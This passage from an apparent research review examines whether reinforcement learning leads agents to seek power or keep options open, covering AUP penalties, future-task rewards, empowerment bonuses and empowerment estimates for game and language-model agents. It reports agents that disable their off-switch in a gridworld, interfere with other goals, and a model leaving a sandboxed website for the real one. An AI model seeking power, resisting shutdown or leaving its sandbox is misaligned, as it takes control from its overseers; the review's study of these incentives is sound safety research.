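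The result about strong modes applies only partly to reinforcement learning, because Saxe and colleagues assume fixed targets. Most agents learn by *temporal-difference learning*, which trains the estimate for a state towards the reward plus the agent's own discounted estimate for the next state. Lyle and Rowland show that, with a separate estimate for each state, the error along an eigenvector of the transition matrix shrinks at a rate of 1 − γλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. The constant vector, which is the most widely shared pattern, has λ = 1, so the agent learns it last. At γ = 0.9, its error shrinks at a rate of 0.1, a tenth of the rate for a vector with λ = 0.

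The features can also change during training. In a four-room gridworld, Lyle and Rowland trained ten features and the output weights together on twenty predictions. One feature first resembled a smooth pattern across the rooms, then turned into the most jagged pattern the environment allows. They leave explaining this change to future work.

In *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) let the output weights adapt as well. They find that the learning method determines which d-dimensional set of patterns the features span. Training on complete returns gives the d leading singular vectors of the successor representation. Temporal-difference learning tends towards the d leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix, which always include the constant eigenvector. The two sets are the same when transitions are symmetric. In a cycle of three states,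 temporal-difference learning with two features never settles.

Their bound for training on complete returns guarantees an average error of ε only if the number of random rewards exceeds the number of features by at least 1/ε². Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 therefore takes at least a hundred more rewards than features, and more if the strength of the modes drops only slightly after the d-th. In experiments with randomly generated fifty-state environments, the features matched the theory. Pretraining on auxiliary rewards also sped up later learning in the four-room gridworld and in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill.

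Larger networks needed surprisingly few tasks. In *Proto-Value Networks*, Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) trained networks on recorded play from Atari games without using the game scores. Each task had an auxiliary reward that was 1 in a random set of game situations and 0 elsewhere, and the network predicted how much of it a player pressing buttons at random would collect. In theory, this training yields the leading singular vectors for the random policy. The researchers then froze the learned features and trained only a linear layer on the real score.

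Across 46 games, these features did better than features from several other pretraining methods. In many games the agent performed nearly as well as DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, after 3.75 million steps of play to DQN's 50 million. In a separate test on five games, the smallest networks did best with ten or fewer auxiliary tasks and the largest with 50 to 100. Farebrother and colleagues can't explain why a network with tens of millions of parameters supports so few tasks. In the linear theory, a network with more features than tasks has room for all of them, so the theory probably overstates how many separate tasks a real network of a given size can learn.

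In a variation closer to the question about options, they replaced the random player's returns with the optimal value for each auxiliary reward. Unlike those returns, optimal values differ on average between a dead end and a lobby. The features became considerably less useful for playing the games, and the researchers think that learning optimal values from recordings was unstable. None of the three papers examined whether the features contained anything like POWER, so the strongest results on random rewards come from a setting in which options have no value on average.

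Lyle and Rowland also trained agents on Atari games with random auxiliary rewards alongside the real score. The auxiliary rewards generally helped in games where the score gives little feedback, such as Montezuma's Revenge, though training was unstable in Seaquest. The gain supports their theory that random rewards keep features from collapsing. It is little evidence that the agents learned to prefer having more options, since richer features would help with any goal.

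### Patterns that affect what the agent does

A mode can account for much of the variance in a network's targets without affecting its actions. The constant mode is the simplest example, because a robot that adds 5 to its estimate for every state acts exactly as before.

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, therefore judges features by how much reward they let an agent collect. In the method he studies, an agent explores an environment without rewards and learns a limited number of features. When it later receives a reward function, it approximates that function as a weighted sum of the features and acts on the approximation without further training. He considers three kinds of unknown reward: random noise in every state, a single random goal, and a few random goals with positive or negative weights.

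The best features are the same for all three. They are the reward functions with the largest *advantage* for their size, where an action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. A constant reward gives every action zero advantage, so it is useless as a feature. In deterministic environments with γ close to 1, the best features vary slowly over long distances, like the map in the corridor. For γ close to 0, they vary sharply between neighbouring actions.

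Ollivier also proves that a common measure of training error, the average squared gap between an estimate and its temporal-difference target, can't identify these features. For noise rewards and single goals, this error depends only on the number of features. So for the argument about options, even a large share of variance wouldn't show that a shared mode guides behaviour.

His results hold only for agents that stay close to a reference policy, because he subtracts a large penalty for departing from it. Having options helps these agents adapt to a reward. To first order, their gain from adapting, after the penalty, is proportional to the average squared advantage under the reference policy.

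For example, this applies to a robot that picks among k rooms, with a reference policy that chooses at random. (The example is not Ollivier's.) If the rewards of the rooms are independent with the same variance, the average squared advantage is proportional to 1 − 1/k. The gain is therefore zero with one room, and about twice as large with ninety-nine rooms as with two. If the rewards were uniformly distributed, a robot that chose freely would gain nearly three times as much from ninety-nine rooms as from two. So options begin to matter as soon as the policy responds to the reward at all, but while the policy is still close to its starting point, they matter less and large sets stand out less.

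A companion paper, *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025), shows how to train directly on the average return over unknown rewards. It also shows, unexpectedly, that an earlier method, VISR, maximises average return over random-noise rewards, apart from a difference in scaling. VISR gives each task a code, trains a policy for each code, and chooses features that make the code as predictable as possible from the states the policy visits. This resembles goal revelation, except that the observer sees single states instead of whole paths.

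Training on an information-theoretic objective can therefore be almost the same as training on an average over rewards, which is closer agreement than the examples with switches and faulty lifts would suggest. But both objectives score a collection of policies, each heading for different states, from a given starting distribution. Neither gives the robot on a particular errand a reason to go where it would have more options.

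### When the network finds out its task

In the companion paper's method, the agent receives the code for its task before it acts. Ollivier proves that the best policy for a code is the optimal policy for the average of all rewards that share that code. If every errand has its own code, the robot should go to the junction with three rooms only when that is best for its errand.

At the other extreme, suppose the code is the same for every errand and the robot never learns anything more about which errand it has. With independent uniform rewards, the average reward is 1/2 everywhere, so every policy is equally good. Not knowing the task therefore gives the robot no reason to seek options, because it can't benefit from them if it never learns which one to choose.

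What makes them valuable is information that arrives later. Suppose the robot learns its reward function after t steps, when it is in state s_t, and behaves optimally from then on. Its expected return is the average reward it collects before that moment, plus γᵗ times the average optimal value of s_t. Rewriting this with the definition of POWER, and multiplying by 1 − γ so that the weights add up to 1, gives

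(1 − γ) Σ γⁱ E[r(s_i)] + γ^(t+1) POWER(s_t)

where the sum runs over the steps from 0 to t. (If outcomes are uncertain, one also averages over the states the robot might reach.) Turner's thesis contains a theorem that links average reward and POWER in this way. If all states have the same average reward, the first part doesn't depend on what the robot does, and the best policy is the one that reaches the state with the most POWER by step t.

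This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect training to produce option-seeking. The training objective itself contains POWER, so the argument doesn't rely on a correlation between tasks, on limited capacity or on what the network learns first. The reward distribution is also the distribution of tasks in training, so it is no longer a researcher's arbitrary choice.

But the incentive depends on when the task arrives. At γ = 0.9, POWER has a weight of 31 percent if the task arrives after ten steps, and less than half a percent if it arrives after fifty. At γ = 0.996, the weight after fifty steps is still more than 80 percent. If some states have a higher average reward than others, the robot may also prefer to collect that reward while it waits.

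The incentive to keep options open also ends when the instruction arrives. Once the robot knows that it has to deliver a parcel, the optimal policy is to take the quickest route, even if that uses up battery charge and lets doors lock behind the robot. If some training episodes give the instruction early and others give it late, the best network goes straight to the goal when it has a task and to the junction when it doesn't. Such a network has learned to keep options open while its task is uncertain, which is narrower than learning to do so on every task.

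A sequence of errands comes closer to creating a lasting incentive. Suppose the robot learns its next errand only when it has finished the current one, and its return covers the whole day. The robot always knows its current task, but the state in which it finishes each errand affects all the later ones. Recharging on the way and leaving doors unlocked therefore increase its return, as long as the delay loses less reward than the later errands gain. If training resets the building and the battery after every errand, this incentive disappears, even with the same hundred errands.

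## Experiments that reward or protect options during training

When tasks give an agent no incentive to keep its options open, researchers can add one to the reward. Several groups have done this by penalising lost options or rewarding preserved ones. Their experiments can serve as interventions to test whether one quantity underlies many goals. If it does, protecting it for a few goals should also protect the agent's ability to achieve goals that are not part of the reward.

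All of these experiments either add a term to the task reward or have no task, so none can show that ordinary task rewards alone produce the same behaviour. The control agents are a closer test because they trained only on the task reward, and they pushed crates into corners and broke vases on the way to their goals. But each had a single task and a fresh environment in every episode, so keeping options open would not have increased its reward.

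### Random rewards in small gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds in 2019. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers' own score for the agent was this reward, minus 2 if it caused a particular side effect. Each of 30 auxiliary rewards gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent learned the Q-values for these rewards over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000.

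The full method also used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead. The researchers compared it with several variants and with *relative reachability*, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

| Gridworld | What the agent should not do | Agents that did it |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Push a crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
| Damage | Bump into a pacing person | No penalty |
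| Correction | Disable its off-switch | No penalty; relative reachability; AUP without a model; AUP compared with the starting state; AUP counting only losses |
| Offset | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back | Relative reachability; AUP compared with never having acted |
| Interference | Stop a pallet on its way to a person | AUP compared with the starting state |

The full AUP method passed all five tests and relative reachability passed three, but this doesn't show that random rewards measure options better. Relative reachability is a special case of AUP with one auxiliary reward per state, and Turner and colleagues expect it would also pass all five if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

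A simple calculation shows how five auxiliary rewards could be enough in Options. Suppose a patient agent can stay wherever it likes, and pushing the crate cuts off half of the states it could have reached. The best state for a random reward is in the lost half with probability 1/2, and in that case the push lowers the attainable utility. Five independent rewards may favor different states, but the push lowers the attainable utility for at least one of them with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 percent. This calculation is not in the paper, and whether the penalty is large enough to make the agent take the detour also depends on λ.

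Under all of them, though, the push brings little benefit, because the agent could already reach anything it can reach afterwards. This is Tarsney's case of inclusion, the least disputed part of the claim that most rewards favour the same states. Options and Damage don't test the harder case, where an agent has to give up some options to get others. The random rewards also assign a separate number to every arrangement of the grid, so a stuck crate affects nearly all of these rewards. It would affect few of the robot's errands if most didn't involve crates.

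The Correction environment distinguishes protecting options from seeking them. An agent that sought options would disable the off-switch, but the full AUP agent allows the shutdown and loses nearly all of its options.

### A single auxiliary reward in SafeLife

A year later, Turner and colleagues needed only one auxiliary reward in the much larger SafeLife game. They collected images of the game while an agent moved at random for 100,000 steps. They then trained an encoder to reduce each image to a single number, together with a second network to reconstruct the image from that number. They used the number as the auxiliary reward without choosing what it would represent. Next, they trained another network for a million steps to predict Q-values for this reward. They then trained the agent for 3.9 million steps in most tasks, while increasing the weight of the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1.

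The researchers scored side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. The task reward did not depend on the green cells. The table compares the AUP agent with an agent trained without a penalty and an agent penalized for every cell that differed from its initial state.

| Task | AUP: reward | AUP: side effects | Plain change penalty |
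|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | About equal | About 75% | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build among more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

These numbers are somewhat unstable. The table lists 28 percent for the first task, but a separate sweep of settings on that task produced the figure of just over half mentioned earlier. Results also varied with the random set of levels.

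Turner and colleagues suspect that attainable utilities share a common factor, so that protecting one protects the rest. A simpler explanation is that the penalty discourages any change. If so, penalising change directly should work about as well, and it did limit side effects about as well in the first three tasks. Nothing in those tasks changes by itself, so the direct penalty is almost the same as the side-effect score.

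On the fourth task, the plain penalty failed and AUP did well. This may not support the common factor, because the plain penalty may have failed due to its baseline rather than its lack of an auxiliary reward. It measures change from the game's initial state, so the agent is penalised for cells that appear at random. AUP compares each action with doing nothing, which removes most of that problem. Separating the two explanations would require penalising plain change relative to doing nothing, and none of the five agents in the study did that.

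The simpler reading needs amending, because AUP's penalty does discourage changes that take long to undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no optimal value differs between them by more than (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At the study's γ of 0.97, this limit is 1 for a single step, 8.8 for ten steps, and 33 for a change that the agent can't undo. They report that the AUP agent could move crates with little penalty, while the plain penalty constrained its agent more.

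With that amendment, it explains the SafeLife results at least as well as a common factor does. The study measured effects on green cells, not on the attainable utility of other rewards. The encoder compresses an image that includes the green cells, so destroying them could change its output even if most rewards had nothing in common. The researchers also didn't run a version that counted only losses, so we don't know whether the penalised changes were mostly losses.

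A third possibility is that the penalty helps the agent learn its task. On the first task, the unpenalised agent needed 2 million steps to reach its final reward, and the AUP agent matched that reward 1.4 million steps after it began training on the task. Turner and colleagues call this intriguing, since an extra reward usually speeds up learning only if its designer knows the task. Too large a penalty hindered learning, and at the highest weights the agent stopped moving.

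### Paying for tasks that come later

AUP penalises changes in attainable utility, but one can also pay an agent for having it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, assume that an unknown second task follows the current one, without a reset in between. The second task is to reach some goal state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. The agent receives an extra reward of

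β × D × average of Vᵢ(s)

where Vᵢ(s) is the optimal value for goal i, equal to γ to the power of the number of steps needed to reach it (on average, if chance is involved). D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, and β sets how much the future counts. The researchers chose the highest β that still let the agent complete its current task. The extra reward is thus average attainable utility itself, over simple goals.

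Rewarding the agent for this average created a new problem. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a person who eats it. The agent took the dish off the belt before the person could eat it because some future tasks involve the dish, although this had nothing to do with its current task. Krakovna and colleagues call this an *interference incentive*.

The incentive doesn't depend on having many future tasks. In the paper's smallest example, the agent by default moves permanently from state 0 to state 1, but it can stay in state 0 and keep both states reachable. It has an incentive to stay if the probability that the future task is to reach state 0 is more than 1 − γ times the probability that the task is to reach state 1, or more than one hundredth of it when γ = 0.99.

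To remedy this, Krakovna and colleagues simulate a reference agent that follows the default, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode. For each goal, the real agent gets credit only for what the reference agent could also achieve. In a deterministic world, this means replacing Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of the two agents' values, which they prove removes the incentive to interfere. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode, counting interference in the sushi world and side effects in the others.

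| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, compared with the default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, estimated by a network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Network estimate, compared with the default | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

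The second row matters most for the idea of a common factor, because a reward for being able to return to the start is the same method with a single future task. In the box world, the agent has to move a box to reach its goal, and either way of moving it puts the starting state out of reach. The attainable utility of returning to the start is therefore zero either way, so the agent took the shorter path and pushed the box into a corner. A sample of ten future tasks was enough to prevent this. Protecting one goal therefore doesn't generally protect the others, even though a single auxiliary reward worked in SafeLife.

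Like the AUP penalty, this remedy discourages changes that leave average attainable utility the same. For example, if an action swaps two goals' default values of 0.9 and 0.1, their average stays at 0.5, but the average of each goal's smaller value is only 0.1. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about empowerment, which could stay the same if an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase that would then break.

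In the last two rows, a network estimates the value of each goal by combining five numbers for the current state with five for the goal. Using these estimates prevented between 65 and 88 percent of the side effects, so a few shared patterns seem to capture much of what matters for many goals. But the weights on these patterns could differ between goals, as in the corridor, where the main pattern is weighted in opposite directions for goals at opposite ends. Five was the smallest size the researchers tried, so the result doesn't show how well a single pattern would work.

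### Empowerment as a bonus during training

If control over the future helps with most tasks, a bonus for it should help agents learn tasks that have little else in common. Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, added such a bonus to the task reward. When an agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the bonus is proportional to

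log p(a | s′, s) − log π(a | s)

where π is the probability with which the agent picks the action, and p is the probability that an observer who sees only the two states would assign to it. On average, this equals the mutual information between the action and the next state. The agent adds up the bonuses over future steps, so it comes to value states from which it can reach many others.

Leibfried and colleagues tested two ways of combining reward and empowerment on simulated robots, with ten runs per task. The first optimised both together. The second learned empowerment separately and added it to the reward of soft actor-critic (SAC), then among the best algorithms for such tasks. Early in training, both methods did better than the standard algorithms on three pendulum tasks. The first also learned faster on a four-legged robot, and the second on a hopping robot and a humanoid.

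By the end of training, the advantage had mostly disappeared. The first version beat two older algorithms on almost every task but did not consistently beat SAC. Adding the bonus to SAC did not always help. The main plots show the best average reward so far, which hides any later decline. Leibfried and colleagues explain the mixed results by noting that a task can give high reward in states with little empowerment. In their gridworld, for example, the goal has low empowerment because reaching it ends the episode.

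The overlap between the two bonuses may be another reason. SAC already rewards the agent for varying its actions, with a bonus of −log π(a | s). If the action can always be identified from the next state, p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the two bonuses are identical. They differ only where several actions have the same result or where randomness makes their results hard to tell apart.

The choice of tasks also favours empowerment. Catenacci Volpi and Polani note in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* that maximising empowerment alone is enough to balance a pendulum or a bicycle, which a natural reward for those tasks would also encourage. The early gains show that control and reward increase together in some tasks, and the final results suggest that agents trained on reward alone can eventually do as well.

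In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), Massari, Biehl and colleagues used a similar bonus in tasks where the only reward comes at the very end. Two networks predicted what the agent would see next, one from its current view and the other from that view plus its action. The bonus was how much knowing the action improved the prediction. For comparison, a "curious" agent got a bonus for views that a network compressed poorly, which are usually unfamiliar.

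The researchers ran each agent ten times per task and recorded the number of steps until it first succeeded in eight episodes in a row. In a chain of three rooms, the empowerment agent needed 0.67 million steps on average, compared with 6.7 million for the agent without a bonus and 0.33 million for the curious agent. When the agents had to fetch a key and unlock a door, their results did not differ significantly. In a corridor with a hidden key, the empowerment agent was fastest with 0.21 million steps, compared with 0.25 million for the agent without a bonus and 0.28 million for the curious agent.

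These results are weak evidence for a common quantity. The curious agent's bonus does not reward control, yet it helped most in the only task where bonuses made a dramatic difference. The curiosity and empowerment bonuses may both work mainly by getting the agent to explore until it finds the reward. Massari and colleagues also tuned the networks by hand for each environment, and their bonus approximates empowerment only under three assumptions that they do not test. They call for more research before anyone concludes that empowerment drives exploration.

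### Goals that change or arrive late

The delayed-task theorem implies that an agent should value options most when it doesn't yet know its final goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested something close to this. They define *goal-directed empowerment* as the most information an agent's actions can carry about its later state, using only ways of acting whose expected return meets some minimum. A parameter μ sets how much the goal counts. They computed every policy from a complete map of the gridworld, so their results concern planning, not what a network learns.

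In a small grid, average two-step empowerment was 1.93 bits if the agent ignored its goal and close to zero if it had to act optimally, so pursuing the goal left it almost no options. At low values of μ, the agent stopped at the entrance of a narrow tunnel, or a few cells short of a goal at the edge of the grid, and never finished. Harris expected this behavior from an agent that preferred POWER at every step.

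In the main test, the shortest path to the goal led through a tunnel, but an agent with a low μ took a longer route around the tunnel. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random cell. Over 10,000 simulations, the low-μ agent collected about as much reward after the change as the one that took the shortest path. Catenacci Volpi and Polani write that it "might be slightly better".

This test directly compares two of the measures. If an agent acts optimally after the goal changes, its expected return is the attainable utility of its cell, averaged over random goals. The test therefore measures whether seeking three-step empowerment brings the agent to cells where this average is high, and the benefit was small at best. However, the agent kept its low μ after the change, which may have cancelled some of the benefit of its better position. The goal also changed in every trial. If it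 had stayed the same, the longer route would only have reduced the agent's return.

In another gridworld, the agent could choose between two goals from the start. One route led through cells with an extra penalty and the other through cells where the agent often slipped. The agent accepted the penalty to avoid slipping when empowerment had more weight, but took the slippery route, as an optimal policy would, when it had less. In both cases, the agent first went up the middle of the grid and put off the choice for as long as it could. Since it did this even with less weight on empowerment, waiting probably reduced its reward only slightly, and the test doesn't show how much reward an agent would give up to keep both goals available.

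### Groups that seek empowerment without a task

The more recent *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* removes the task altogether. Each simulated agent moves to increase its own empowerment, which it computes by treating the other agents' actions as noise. When a tendon connects two pendulums, they cooperate if their strength is similar, but if one is stronger, it dominates the other. The same objective can therefore lead to cooperation or dominance, even though the agents have no opposing goals.

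In a simulated flock of 125 agents, seeking empowerment splits the group into two bands that move in opposite directions. In an earlier flock model, each agent maximised the number of distinct views it could reach, and the flock stayed together and shared a heading. These behaviours are nearly opposite, although both objectives reward agents for keeping many futures within reach. The comparison is not controlled, because the earlier agents saw their neighbours through a simple retina and chose among a few fixed actions, while the newer ones move continuously and use different sensors.

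## Empowerment measured in trained agents

If training on ordinary tasks taught networks to seek options, more successful agents might have more empowerment. Several groups have measured both success and empowerment in agents ranging from simple game players to language models.

### What a record of behaviour can show

Channel capacity depends on the actions an agent could have taken, but a record of its behaviour contains only the actions it took. Researchers therefore estimate *realised empowerment*, the mutual information between those actions and what followed.

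Suppose two robots start in the middle of a long corridor, each equally likely to go left or right. The first has a task at one end and keeps going in the direction of its first step. The second picks a new direction at random at every step. Both have the same options and the same capacity, but the first robot's first step carries 1 bit of information about where it will be ten steps later, while the second robot's carries only 0.08 bits.

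Over longer horizons, realised empowerment partly measures whether an agent follows through on what it starts, which also helps it complete tasks. Competence can therefore raise both the empowerment score and the task score of an agent that has no preference for keeping options open. If competence has a correlation of 0.8 with each score and nothing else connects them, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.8², or 0.64. Even a strong correlation across agents therefore doesn't show that any of them pursues empowerment.

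Over a single step, competence can instead reduce realised empowerment. It can't exceed the information in the agent's choice of action, which is zero if the agent always takes the one best action in each situation.

### Agents that play video games

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) recorded the behaviour of seven agents in the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. One agent trained on the game score alone. Four were curiosity agents, which earn a bonus for observations they predict badly, and two of these also received the score. The sixth agent pressed buttons at random, and the seventh did nothing. Five of the seven also played a Minecraft task that rewards collecting wood. The recordings cover 2.1 billion steps.

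The researchers shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, which made it feasible to count how often each action in each image led to each next image. From these counts they computed the one-step mutual information between action and next image, given the current image. They also computed two measures unrelated to control. *Input entropy* is high if an agent encounters many different images about equally often, and *information gain* is high if it observes many different transitions.

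The table gives each measure's correlation with task reward. Its last column is not in the paper but follows from the scores published there.

| Environment | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment | Empowerment, without the idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 | −0.32 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
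| Minecraft | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 | unclear |
| Combined | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 | near 0 |

The combined correlations are statistically significant, but those for single environments are not, because each is based on at most seven agents. Matusch and colleagues present the single-environment correlations only as exploratory.

The idle agent accounts for most of the link between empowerment and reward. It earns no reward, and its empowerment is zero because it uses only one action, although the games offer every agent the same moves. Without it, the correlation changes sign in Breakout and becomes negative in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minecraft, the other four agents earned almost identical rewards, so the correlation can't be determined from the rounded scores. Whatever the Minecraft correlation is, the combined figure would be between about −0.2 and 0.15. Without the idle agent, input entropy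 is also no longer positively correlated with reward in Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, but its correlation in Breakout remains 0.85.

A different kind of agent had the most empowerment in each game. In Breakout it was the random agent, because nearly every button press moves the paddle. In Montezuma's Revenge it was a curiosity agent that earned no reward, and the agent with by far the highest reward had about half as much empowerment. The agent trained purely on the score came first only in Seaquest, where most useful actions are tied to the score.

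Matusch and colleagues also measured how similar the agents were to human players, using the share of distinct images that both had encountered. All three measures correlated more strongly with this similarity than with reward. The correlations with similarity were 0.89 for input entropy, 0.79 for information gain and 0.66 for empowerment. The idle agent matters here too, since excluding it in Breakout lowers the correlation between empowerment and human similarity from 0.93 to 0.32.

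Input entropy and information gain correlated at 0.95 with each other, but only at 0.66 and 0.55 with empowerment. Any common factor in these agents' behaviour looks more like seeing a lot of the game than controlling it. The empowerment estimate covers only one step, though, and a measure over longer horizons might rank the agents differently.

### Language models in text games

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use a longer horizon. For each step, they pick a random later moment, with distant moments less likely, and estimate how much information the agent's action gives about the state at that moment. They then average over the states the agent visits. They propose this average as a measure of general ability that doesn't require specifying goals, and they don't claim that the agents pursue it.

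Counting doesn't work for text, because the same situation can appear in many different words. Their estimator, EELMA, therefore uses a pretrained text encoder to turn observations and actions into lists of numbers. It then trains two predictors to pick the observation that actually came later out of a batch that also contains observations from other runs. One predictor receives only the current observation, and the other also receives the action. The difference between their scores approximates

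log P(later observation | observation, action) − log P(later observation | observation)

and its average is the estimate of empowerment.

The researchers could check the estimates against direct counts in two text games: a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between rods. Across states, the rank correlation between estimates and counts was between 0.80 and 0.94. When another model reworded every observation in the grid game, the typical error was 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 for EELMA. For the reworded Tower of Hanoi, the main text gives a typical error of 0.13 bits, which is hard to reconcile with an appendix that gives an average estimate of 0.03 bits where the true value was about 0.30.

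Empowerment and reward changed together when the agents were modified. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered average empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting agents remember three previous steps instead of none raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Among the open models, empowerment grew with size in the Qwen2.5 family but not clearly in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2.

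One would expect these results from competence alone. The instruction to reason made the models better at reaching the goal in the prompt, without any training to want more options. Because the goal varied between runs, a model that could reach its goals steered towards different states in different runs, which is what the estimator detects. Another of the paper's tests shows how this steering differs from capacity. When the researchers added boxes or disks, the agents realised a smaller share of the maximum empowerment the game allowed, and their rewards fell too.

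Song and colleagues also cite a theorem in support of their proposal. It states that, for an agent that cares enough about the future, the square root of empowerment is at most a constant times the average return over many rewards. But the theorem assumes that the agent already favours actions with higher expected reward, so it connects empowerment with average reward only for agents that already pursue their rewards with some success. It also assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states, and the return includes a bonus for varied actions.

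### Websites and customer service

The same group then tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. In three of its four domains, the correlation between empowerment and discounted reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. A rank correlation across four models without ties can only be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, so these figures presumably count the three estimation runs for each model as separate points, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Across all sixteen combinations of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39, below the roughly 0.50 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

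The result also depends on how one scores success. Discounted reward is lower when an agent takes longer, and OpenAI's o3 generally took longer than GPT-4o.

| Domain | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o3 | Empowerment, GPT-4o | Empowerment, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 14.4% | 12.2% | 0.51 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 14.2% | 17.1% | 0.71 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Shopping | 12.8% | 15.0% | 0.69 bits | 0.55 bits |
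| Shopping administration | 14.8% | 17.0% | 0.46 bits | 0.36 bits |

In total, GPT-4o completed 92 of 655 tasks and o3 completed 99, but GPT-4o had at least 24 percent more empowerment in every domain. The two models were about equally competent at completing tasks, and their difference in empowerment was associated with speed instead.

In the shopping domain, empowerment had no clear relation to reward. Song and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck there was reasoning about prices, which has little to do with reaching more pages. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B had about as much empowerment as o3 but performed poorly. In about 40 percent of its runs, it left the copy of the site for external pages, mostly the real Reddit. Those pages increased the variety of what it could reach but didn't help it complete its tasks, much like the useless switches in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example.

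On τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to serve simulated customers, the researchers compared three sizes of Qwen2.5. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. On retail tasks, of which the models completed only 3 to 7 percent, the order reversed. The smaller models invented invalid tool calls, and each kind produced its own error message. Their actions therefore strongly predicted what came next, although these calls controlled only which error appeared.

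Over both kinds of task, the correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.71, but it was calculated from only six points. Simpler measures of variety mostly did worse. For example, the entropy of the states an agent visited had a correlation with reward of −0.71 on τ-bench and 0.16 on WebArena. This is some evidence that empowerment captures more than how varied an agent's behaviour is. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the relation could differ for models that complete most of their tasks.

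### Moments of high empowerment

EELMA can also score single actions. In the text games, moves that changed the state scored much higher than invalid moves, which changed nothing. Song and colleagues also ran a test closer to the kind of access that matters for safety. They removed the automatic login from the shopping administration website, so the agent had to find and enter a username and password. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in during 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never logged in, and neither did GPT-4o in 20 runs without memory.

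Typing valid credentials had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits per run, compared with −0.09 bits for typing invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative value reflects error in the estimate. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because only 22 username entries were invalid.

The method found a step that opened up much of the site, though no one had labelled logins as important. That could be useful for monitoring. The peak doesn't show that GPT-4o sought access for its own sake. The assigned tasks required logging in, and the standard prompt mentions a page that lists the credentials, so an agent that wanted only to finish its task would have produced the same peak.

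### Combining elements in Little Alchemy 2

Researchers can also test whether empowerment predicts a single agent's choices, instead of correlating it across agents. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) studied 29,493 people playing Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements to create up to 720 others. The element "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to only one. People tended to create elements that increased the number of combinations available to them.

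*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* cites other evidence that people are sensitive to empowerment. Melnikoff and colleagues found that adults maximised empowerment and linked it to flow, the feeling of effortless mastery. Yiu and colleagues found that children and adults used empowerment as a cue when working out what causes what.

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, gave five language models the same game, with 500 attempts per run. People found 42 elements on average in 500 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B found 9, Llama 3.1 70B found 25 and GPT-4o found 35. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, did better than people, finding 85 and 177.

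The researchers then used a regression to predict which elements each player would choose, from the element's empowerment and how rarely the player had used it. Most of the models tended to choose rarely used elements, and their weight on empowerment was close to zero. Only o1 had a higher weight on empowerment than people did. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, strengthened the tendency to choose rarely used elements but left the weight on empowerment unchanged.

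So o1 was both the best player and the one whose choices tracked empowerment most closely. Competence could explain this too, because it enters the definition. The empowerment of a combination is

P(the two elements combine) × Σ P(result is i) × E(i)

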